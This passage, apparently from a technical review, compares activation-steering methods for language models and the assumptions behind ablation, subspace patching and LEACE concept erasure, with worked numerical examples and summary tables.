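The obvious alternative to steering is prompting, which puts an instruction before the user's question. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes a prompting baseline because it is simple and flexible. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) compared prompting with several steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried to reduce toxic text (on two datasets), angry text and sycophancy, which is agreeing with the user regardless of the facts.

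A method counts as successful if it reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 while perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) stayed below 1.5 times normal. The last three columns give the reductions for Llama, with a dash where no setting succeeded.

| Method | Successes in 8 tests | Toxicity (first dataset) | Anger | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 4 | 0.110 | – | 0.202 |
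| Difference of means, one layer | 5 | 0.090 | 0.023 | – |
| Difference of means, several layers | 5 | 0.114 | 0.038 | – |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 5 | – | – | 0.356 |
| LoReFT (trained low-rank edits to activations) | 1 | – | – | – |
| CircuitSteer (SAE directions, several layers) | 8 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.156 |

Prompting and the difference of means were about equally dependable here. Both reduced toxicity in the same three tests, but only the difference of means reduced anger, and only prompting reduced sycophancy (in Llama). But each test used only 50 prompts that called for the unwanted behaviour, so a reduction of 0.02 could easily be chance. Perplexity also doesn't reveal when steering makes text repetitive, because repetitive text is very predictable. When CircuitSteer reduced toxicity in Llama, perplexity was about half its normal level.

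The probe directions produced the largest reduction in four of the eight tests, including two with Gemma that the table doesn't show. Probes estimate filters, so this is some evidence against the view that steering should always use the pattern. But the method also acts on individual attention heads, which may explain its success.

Constant vectors can do much more when researchers train them on results. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) rewarded models for correct answers to maths problems and adjusted only a vector added to the residual stream. The paper cites the team's earlier finding that one such vector per layer can match full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. A single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B achieved more than half of the improvement from full training. Some limits of difference-of-means steering therefore come from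 how researchers choose the vector rather than from keeping it constant.

The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", and putting "To" at the end of the prompt gave about three-quarters of the same gain without any steering. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step", and adding it to the prompt worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely token. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which was applied at every position, also disturbed later tokens where it was not needed.

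The trained vectors also changed as they passed through the model, as concept vectors did in the steering-awareness experiments. One layer later, the shifts for different tokens still pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine of at least 0.8 with their average). In later layers, the shifts spread out in direction and were almost perpendicular to the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained at those layers. Vectors at different layers can therefore improve the same behaviour in different ways.

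### Affine maps and clusters

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a shorter account of the 36-dataset study, leave open whether its findings extend to methods that also multiply the activation by a matrix. Such affine maps drop the assumption of equal covariance. For Gaussian groups with means m₁ and m₂, Abdullaev and colleagues give the optimal transport map as

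T(x) = m₂ + A(x − m₁),

where the matrix A turns the first group's covariance into the second's. With equal covariances, A changes nothing and the map is a constant shift.

On a single axis, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the activations without the concept are normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, and those with it are normally distributed with mean +1 and standard deviation 0.5. Adding 2 to every activation in the first group leaves 31% of them below 0, the midpoint between the original means. The affine map also shrinks distances from the mean by a factor of four, so only 2.3% remain below 0. An activation at −5 moves to −3 under the shift and to 0 under the affine map.

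A full matrix is hard to estimate when activations have several thousand coordinates. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes two methods, AcT and LinEAS, that fit a separate one-dimensional map to each coordinate instead. This needs far less data but ignores how coordinates vary together. If two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 without the concept and 0 with it, while their variances stay the same, the separate maps reduce to a constant shift.

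An affine map still treats each condition as one Gaussian cloud. Abdullaev and colleagues instead divide each condition into clusters, which in toxic text might be insults and threats. They pair the clusters by optimal transport and move each activation by an average of the clusters' shifts, weighted toward nearby clusters. *IDEEA* (2026) also matches clusters, and one version uses only the nearest cluster's direction.

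In *One Vector or Many?*, Makarov (2026) proves that the average of these cluster shifts, weighted by cluster size, always equals the difference of means. Suppose two equally large clusters lie at 0 and 4 on an axis, and their targets lie at 6 and 10. Pairing them in order gives shifts of 6 and 6, while crossing the pairs gives 10 and 2. Either way, the average shift is 6. Using clusters therefore makes a difference only if different activations receive clearly different mixtures of the shifts.

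With its default settings, the code of Abdullaev and colleagues clusters the averages of whole texts but then moves single tokens. These averages lie close together and far from any one token, so each token is about equally far from all of them. Makarov compared the code with adding the difference of means at every layer, using Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B. In all eight tests, the two methods were equivalent to within 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity. Abdullaev and colleagues had reported 21% less toxicity on Gemma-2-2B than with the coordinate-by-coordinate map, but Makarov did not see this advantage.

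Makarov then clustered individual tokens and built a map that changes each token mainly according to its nearest clusters. At strength 3, the difference of means removed 85% of the toxicity on Gemma and 76% on Granite. The new map left 39% less toxicity than the difference of means did on Gemma, and 61% less on Granite. Two other toxicity classifiers also showed the gain on Granite, but only one of them showed it on Gemma. At the same strength, the map's text had somewhat higher perplexity than the text from the difference of means. When the strengths were set to reach the same toxicity, the map's perplexity was 7% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite.

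It is unclear how much of this gain comes from treating tokens differently. As a control, Makarov used the same clusters to build a map that gave nearly every token the same shift, in a slightly different direction from the difference of means. This map left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means on both models. Much of the improvement on Gemma, and perhaps half of it on Granite, could therefore come from a better constant vector.

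The theory doesn't explain these gains well either. Optimal transport justifies a strength of 1, where the new map's advantages of 4% and 6% were not statistically significant. The clear gains appeared at strengths 2 and 3, which move activations past their targets.

### Rotation instead of addition

Rotation methods change the activation's direction but keep its length. Because most transformer blocks normalise their input, the length of an added vector has a different effect on long and short activations. A rotation avoids this by setting the angle directly. If x has length r, s is the unit concept direction and u is the unit vector along the part of x perpendicular to s, then

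y = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)·u)

has length r and a cosine of γ with the concept direction.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether ignoring an activation's length is justified. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets covering sentiment, truthfulness and toxicity. Linear probes worked almost as well on activations rescaled to length 1 as on the originals, while probes that saw only the length did little better than chance. The information about these concepts was therefore mostly in the activations' direction.

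The activation's length still affected the quality of the text. With strong steering (γ = 0.7), making the rotated activation 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. Moderate lengthening reduced perplexity by up to a factor of 1.8 with little change in the steering effect. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation leaves more room for other information.

The geometry may offer a more specific explanation. If x starts perpendicular to the concept direction, rotating it to γ = 0.7 shrinks everything else in x to 71% of its original size. Adding a vector to reach the same angle leaves the rest of x intact and makes the activation 40% longer. The next block normalises its input, so it receives almost the same input in both cases. But its output is then added to the residual stream, and it changes a longer stream proportionally less. Aparin and Gaintseva tried length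 increases of at most 20%, so the best length could be closer to that of plain addition.

Setting all activations to one angle also removes real differences between them. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested a related method that rotates the part of each activation in a fixed plane to a fixed angle. The method improved results on sycophancy by only 2.2 percentage points on average. The paper attributes the small gain to using the same angle for every input when sycophancy varies in degree.

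### Strength that depends on the input

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) points out that uniform steering assumes every input lacks the wanted property. In the worked example, an activation already at +1 would move to +3. One remedy is to measure the concept first and add only as much as necessary. If w is a filter for the concept, v is the steering vector and c is the desired reading, the strength is

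α(x) = max(0, (c − w·x)/(w·v)).

This method raises readings of w·x that are below c to c and leaves higher ones unchanged. It no longer needs one strength to suit every prompt, but it relies more on the assumptions about reading activations. For example, if the noise in w·x grows later in the text, the method will steer some tokens too much and others too little.

Searching for the best steering strength for each token in the English-to-Chinese experiment showed a considerable potential gain, but researchers disagree on a practical rule for choosing that strength. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) steers less when an activation already points in the desired direction, and reduces or stops steering on prompts unlike its training examples. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) instead allows larger changes to activations that already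 express the feature, to avoid distorting unrelated ones.

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected coordinates by a factor instead of adding to them, so a coordinate at 0 stays at 0 and a large one changes most. The edit therefore adapts to the input without a separate detector. The method assumes that individual coordinates are meaningful units, which is doubtful because neurons can be polysemantic.

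### Directions from sparse autoencoders

SAE methods take their steering directions from a dictionary. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features whose activity correlates with correct answers and adds their decoder directions. It sets each feature's strength to its average value on successful examples, which keeps the change within the range the model normally produces.

Steering with SAE features weakens the need for independence. Where the difference of means would mix French with recipes, an SAE may represent the two separately, so a researcher can inspect the selected features and leave out those for recipes. But the method depends more on separability, because the SAE must have learned the right directions, and absorption or missing features can prevent that. Adding the chosen direction still relies on additivity.

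CircuitSteer adds averages of decoder directions at four or five layers. It selects features that are active together and have similar directions at successive layers, so that the additions reinforce each other. When Saadatinia and colleagues stopped requiring similar directions, the text became much less fluent on the hardest behaviours. CircuitSteer was the only method to succeed in all eight of their tests, but it had the largest effect in only three. Its advantage over the difference of means at several layers was small for toxicity in Llama (0.128 against 0.114) and larger for anger (0.091 against 0.038), so using several layers does not explain all of its effect.

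### Curved paths

Adding a constant vector can fail when a concept lies along a curve. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, and a researcher wants to steer it one day forward. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Friday to Saturday. The seven steps cancel when averaged, so the difference of means is zero. A rotation by one-seventh of a turn works for every day.

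*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) learns such paths for models that generate images from text. An encoder e(x) estimates how far along the path an activation lies, and a function p gives the point at each position. The steering vector is

v(x) = p(e(x) + α) − p(e(x)),

which depends on the starting point. If the path is a straight line, p(z) = c + zw, the formula gives αw and the method reduces to constant addition.

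*Curveball Steering* (2026) compared curved and straight steering on artificial activations scattered over part of a sphere. Curved steering did better when the surface was strongly curved, and straight steering moved activations further off the surface as its strength increased. The experiment shows when curvature should matter, but not how strongly curved concepts are in language models. Curved methods still need an accurate reading of the concept, because an error in e(x) gives the wrong starting point and therefore the wrong direction.

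### Methods and assumptions

In the table, "kept" means a method relies on the assumption about as much as plain addition does, "eased" means it relies on it less, and "dropped" means it does not need it. Equal covariance means that the noise has the same covariance with and without the concept. Almost every method keeps the independence assumption, because almost all of them learn from examples with and without the concept, and a confound in those examples affects curved paths and affine maps as much as constant vectors.

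| Method | Equal covariance | Independence | Separability | Stationarity | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, every token | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Difference of means, first tokens only | Kept | Kept | Kept | Eased | Kept |
| Constant vector trained on results | Dropped | Dropped | Eased | Kept | Eased |
| Affine map | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Kept | Eased |
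| Shifts between clusters | Eased | Kept | Kept | Eased | Eased |
| Rotation to a fixed angle | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Eased | Eased |
| Strength set by a detector | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Eased |
| SAE decoder directions | Kept | Eased | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Curved path | Eased | Kept | Kept | Kept | Eased |

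## What ablation and erasure methods assume

Researchers usually ablate part of a model to find out what a behaviour depends on. If removing the output of one attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention block) makes the answers worse, the head presumably mattered. Later layers still take a full vector as input, so the researcher has to replace the removed output with something, and the choice of replacement determines what counts as signal.

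### What replaces the removed part

Let c be the output of one head. Over many prompts it has mean μ and total variance V, the sum of the variances of its coordinates.

Zero ablation replaces c with zeros. It treats everything the head writes as signal, including any constant it writes on every prompt. Such a constant cannot distinguish French from English, but later layers may rely on it, so removing it can do damage unrelated to the concept. The altered activation is also unnatural if the head's real outputs are never near zero.

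Mean ablation replaces a component's output c with its average μ. This treats only the variation around μ as signal and keeps μ as constant background. The replacement is unnatural if no real output lies near μ.

Resample ablation replaces c with the head's output on another prompt. This treats whatever differs between the two prompts as the signal and leaves what they share in place. If the prompts are "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", the landmark changes while the language and the type of question stay the same. The inserted value comes from a real prompt, but there may be no text that produces it together with the rest of the activation, for example if the rest comes from a French text and the new value from an English one. The combination is typical only if c is independent of the rest.

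The average squared length of the change is ‖μ‖² + V for zero ablation, V for mean ablation and 2V for resampling. If the constant part μ has length 5 and V = 4, the typical lengths are 5.4, 2 and 2.8. Mean ablation makes the smallest average squared change of any fixed replacement, while resampling preserves the head's natural variation. If the later layers were linear, the average output over many resamples would equal the output after mean ablation, so a gap between the two shows that the later layers are nonlinear.

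Projection removes the component of an activation x along a unit vector v, leaving x − (v·x)v. This assumes that the coordinate along v is the signal and that everything perpendicular to v is noise that should stay. Projection sets the coordinate to 0, but 0 may not mean that the concept is absent. Suppose the coordinate averages 5 on prompts the model refuses and 3 on prompts it answers. Projection then shifts activations on the answered prompts by 3 on average, more than the difference of 2 between the groups. Setting the coordinate to 3 would be a better way to remove refusal.

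Adding Gaussian noise to an activation assumes that the signal is whatever the noise can drown out. Hiding one feature of value 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 1 along that feature's direction. At a width of 4,096, white noise of that strength has a length of about 64, while an activation with 50 nearly perpendicular features of value 1 has a length of about 7. The next normalisation shrinks every feature's reading to about a ninth of what it would be without the noise, so white noise cannot test one feature alone. Fel and colleagues list a narrower version that adds noise only along v. This leaves the other directions alone, but strong noise still produces readings that no text would.

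These replacements affect circular features differently. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle. If the days are equally common, mean ablation moves them all to the centre, where there is no day. In Llama 3.1 8B, sentences that left the day ambiguous moved the activation inwards, so later layers may treat the centre as uncertainty about the day rather than as "no day".

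Resampling moves Monday to another real day. Projecting out Monday's direction moves Monday to the centre of the circle, but it also moves Tuesday from (0.62, 0.78) to (0, 0.78) and flattens the whole circle onto a line. The seven days still have different positions on that line, so a detector could tell them apart if noise were low. Gaussian noise moves almost every point off the circle. Zero ablation moves all the days to the origin, which may be far from the circle.

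### Compensation by later components

A head's direct effect on a token's score is how much the score would change if the head were removed and every later component's output stayed the same. The total effect also includes how later components respond to the removal. The total effect may be larger, because removing a head can disrupt later computations.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They ran 1,209 factual prompts and replaced each attention layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. In the middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the score that the model's preferred answer had lost. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in this compensation.

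Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late MLP blocks that lowered the preferred answer's score less than they normally do. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so training with missing parts cannot explain the compensation.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect, so the prediction improved without the head.

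Some of this repair happens without any response from another head or MLP block. The final normalisation divides the activation by a number S proportional to its length. If ablation changes S to S′, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1)·(original score) + (S/S′)·(change in direct effect).

Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% difference in length offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but call this a rough indication.

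For one head in Pythia-160M, how often S fell depended on the type of ablation. On the tokens where the head had the largest direct effect, S fell in 91% of cases after resampling, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

Other repair comes from components that normally counteract the ablated one. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied GPT-2 Small after ablating three heads that copy a name into the answer. Two later heads that usually suppress this copying accounted for 39% of the repair. Whole layers can behave similarly. When Patrawala and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often stopped opposing that contribution and partly supplied it instead. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs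 in normal use.

Compensation prevents researchers from adding up the effects of separate ablations. Suppose one component contributes 1 to a score and a later component responds to it in one of two ways:

| Later component's contribution | Effect of removing the earlier component | Effect of removing the later one | Sum of the two effects | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup: 0 normally, 0.7 if the earlier component is missing | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
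| Erasure: −0.7 times the earlier component's contribution | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

The separate effects add up to less than a third of the joint effect when there is a backup, and their sum has the wrong sign when there is erasure. Removing only the earlier component causes a drop of 0.3 in both rows, so that result alone is not enough to distinguish backup from erasure.

Both examples can occur in a linear network. The ablation effects don't add up because the earlier component also acts through the later one, so its total effect already includes that path. The additivity assumption concerns vectors added at the same layer, so it would not make these effects add up. Direct effects do add up if the final normalisation stays fixed, but they omit a component's effects through later components.

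This underestimate is less serious for researchers who only want to know which components matter for a task. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is so unevenly distributed that even a large underestimate rarely changes which components stand out. But on some narrow tasks the repair may be complete, and an ablation would then miss an important component. McGrath and colleagues add that the model is more likely to compensate for the loss of more important components.

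### The subspace patching illusion

Researchers can also resample a single direction, which they call subspace activation patching. To move a concept from prompt A to prompt B along a unit vector v, they replace B's activation with

x_B + (v·x_A − v·x_B)v.

If the model then answers as it would for A, v seems to carry the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be wrong.

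Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The first unit equals the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is zero for every input. Only the third carries x to the output.

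Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The two hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. Their readings along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The difference comes entirely from the disconnected unit.
3. The patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is the same as if the third unit had changed from 1 to 5, but that unit never changed. The patch copied information from a unit with no effect into a unit the network never uses.

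The mistake is to use one direction both to read from the activation and to write to it, which is safe only if the filter and the pattern are the same direction. Here v detects x well, but x moves the activation along (1, 0, 1).

This can happen in many ways in MLP blocks, because their hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the residual stream. At least three-quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions therefore have no effect on the block's output, although they may still vary with the input. Makelov and colleagues used gradient descent to search GPT-2 Small for a direction that controls which of two names completes a sentence. Each sentence introduces two people, mentions that one of them gave something away, and stops just before the recipient's name. They found such a direction in an MLP block that contributes little to this task. They also argue that dormant pathways explain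 why editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't store.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They object first to the test for illusions, which removes the disconnected part of a direction and repeats the patch. A much smaller effect counts as a sign of an illusion. In the three-unit network, the correct direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect, so the test wrongly suggests that the correct direction is an illusion.

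That result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales this vector to length 1. They expect the rescaling to strengthen their objection, but patching along the rescaled vector gives the full output of 5. The misleading direction also gives 5, because both directions leave the same vector after rescaling. The three-unit network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

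Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. The MLP direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' scores but switched the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything and consider the remaining effects ordinary facts about how networks distribute information.

The two sides also want different things from a patch. Setting the activation to (3, 2, 1) is a legitimate way to control the output, but it is a poor explanation of how the network copies numbers, since no input makes the network use the second unit. Patching the correct unit also gives an activation that no input produces, (1, 0, 5), so an unnatural activation alone doesn't show that a patch is misleading. A better check is to compare patching one direction with patching the whole component that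 contains it. If patching the direction has a large effect and patching the component has little, the directional patch may have activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues also consider patches in the residual stream less prone to this problem.

### Removing the filter or the pattern

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) prevents every linear readout from predicting a concept better than a constant guess. Its guarantee rests on a theorem in *LEACE* (2023), which shows that this holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, such as squared error or the usual loss for training classifiers.

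One direction of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, replacing every activation with its group's average never raises a linear readout's average loss. If all the groups have the same average, this replacement makes every activation identical, so the readout can do no better than a constant prediction.

For a yes-or-no concept, let a be the difference of means, μ the overall mean and w = Σₓ⁻¹a the filter, where Σₓ is the covariance of all the activations. LEACE then changes x to

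x − a·(w·(x − μ))/(w·a).

It measures the concept with the filter and subtracts the result along the pattern. Of all linear maps with a constant shift that achieve the guarantee, this one changes the activations least on average.

The earlier two-coordinate example, with pattern (1, 0) and filter (1, −0.9), shows why both directions matter. The table compares LEACE with projecting out either direction, measured from the overall mean.

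| Method | Remaining difference between the averages | Best remaining signal-to-noise ratio | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 2.29 | 0 |
| Project out the filter | (0.45, 0.50) | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Project out the pattern | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.25 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.44 |

Projecting out the filter disables the detector that uses it, because the detector's output becomes constant. But the class averages still differ, so a new linear detector can be trained on what is left. Projecting out the pattern instead makes the averages equal, so no linear detector can separate the classes. LEACE achieves the same result while changing the activations about a third as much, because it uses the second coordinate to predict part of the noise in the first and preserves that part.

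An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a classifier, removes the directions given by its weights from the activations, and repeats with a new classifier. After 20 rounds on BERT had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, classifiers could still predict parts of speech better than the best constant guess. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The two methods also led to different conclusions about where BERT relies on parts of speech, since the iterative method had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. The damage at layer 6 is hard to attribute to the loss of part-of-speech information because nearly half the dimensions had been removed.

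*LEACE* also erased part-of-speech information before every block of several language models. The erasure has to be fitted layer by layer, in order, because erasing the concept at one layer changes the activations at the next. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing a random subspace of the same size left it at 0.69. The random control is weak because it treats the activations as white. At a width of 4,096, 17 random directions contain on average 0.4% of the variance, and the part-of-speech directions could contain far more. Some of the increase in loss may therefore come from removing a large part of the activation, regardless of what it represented.

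### What linear erasure leaves behind

Two groups of activations can have the same mean and still differ. Suppose two equally common groups of Gaussian activations both have mean zero, with covariances diag(1, 4) and diag(4, 1). The first group varies more along the second coordinate, and the second group varies more along the first. No linear readout separates their means, so LEACE removes nothing.

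However, x₁² − x₂² averages −3 in the first group and +3 in the second. Guessing the group from the sign of this quantity is right 70% of the time. Summing the quantity over ten independent pairs of coordinates like (x₁, x₂) raises the accuracy to 98%.

A later layer can make this information linear again. Two rectifiers can compute |x₁|, and another two can compute |x₂|. The difference |x₁| − |x₂| averages −0.8 in one group and +0.8 in the other, so a linear readout of the next layer can use it.

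Fel and colleagues found this pattern in Waterbirds, a dataset of bird images pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They used LEACE to remove linear information about the background at layer 9 of DINOv2, and trained the whole vision model with the eraser in place. At that layer, the original linear detector of the background had an AUC of 0.44, close to the chance level of 0.5, and a refitted linear probe scored 0.59. A nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. The average activations for land and water were equal, but their covariances differed. Both linear detectors recovered within two layers.

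The AUC of 0.59 is consistent with the theorem. An AUC measures how often a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that it can differ from 0.5 even when the two groups have equal means. For example, if every negative example scores 0, while two-thirds of positive examples score 0.5 and the rest score −1, both groups average 0 but the AUC is 0.67.

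The Waterbirds result is limited evidence about language models. Training rewarded DINOv2 for keeping information about the background, which predicted every training label, and the eraser blocked only linear access to it. Training therefore got around the erasure, a possibility that *LEACE* had left open. But a language model that has already been trained cannot adapt to an eraser added later. Its covariances may still carry some information, since Fel and colleagues argue that this is true of every layer of rectifiers. But when they applied LEACE at the last layer of DINOv2, the nonlinear probe failed along with the linear one.

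Linear information can also remain within subgroups. If a concept moves activations one way in texts about nurses and the opposite way in texts about surgeons, the overall averages can be equal even though the concept is still easy to separate within each subgroup. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each class of a task. In *LEACE*, a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's encodings of short biographies. Erasing gender from the encodings reduced the gap between how often the classifier recognised women's and men's professions from 0.198 to 0.084. After retraining on the erased encodings, the classifier had a gap of 0.158.

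### Methods and assumptions

The table shows what each method must assume for the change in the model's output to measure how much the model uses a concept. "Covariance" means the noise must have a particular covariance, or the same covariance with and without the concept. LEACE has two rows because, on the data used to compute its averages, its guarantee about linear readouts requires none of the five assumptions.

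| Method | Covariance | Independence | Separability | Stationarity | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mean ablation | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resample ablation | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Projection along a difference of means | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaussian noise in all coordinates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Patching one direction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
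| Removing a probe's weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LEACE, to block linear readouts | No | No | No | No | No |
| LEACE, to measure the use of a concept | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
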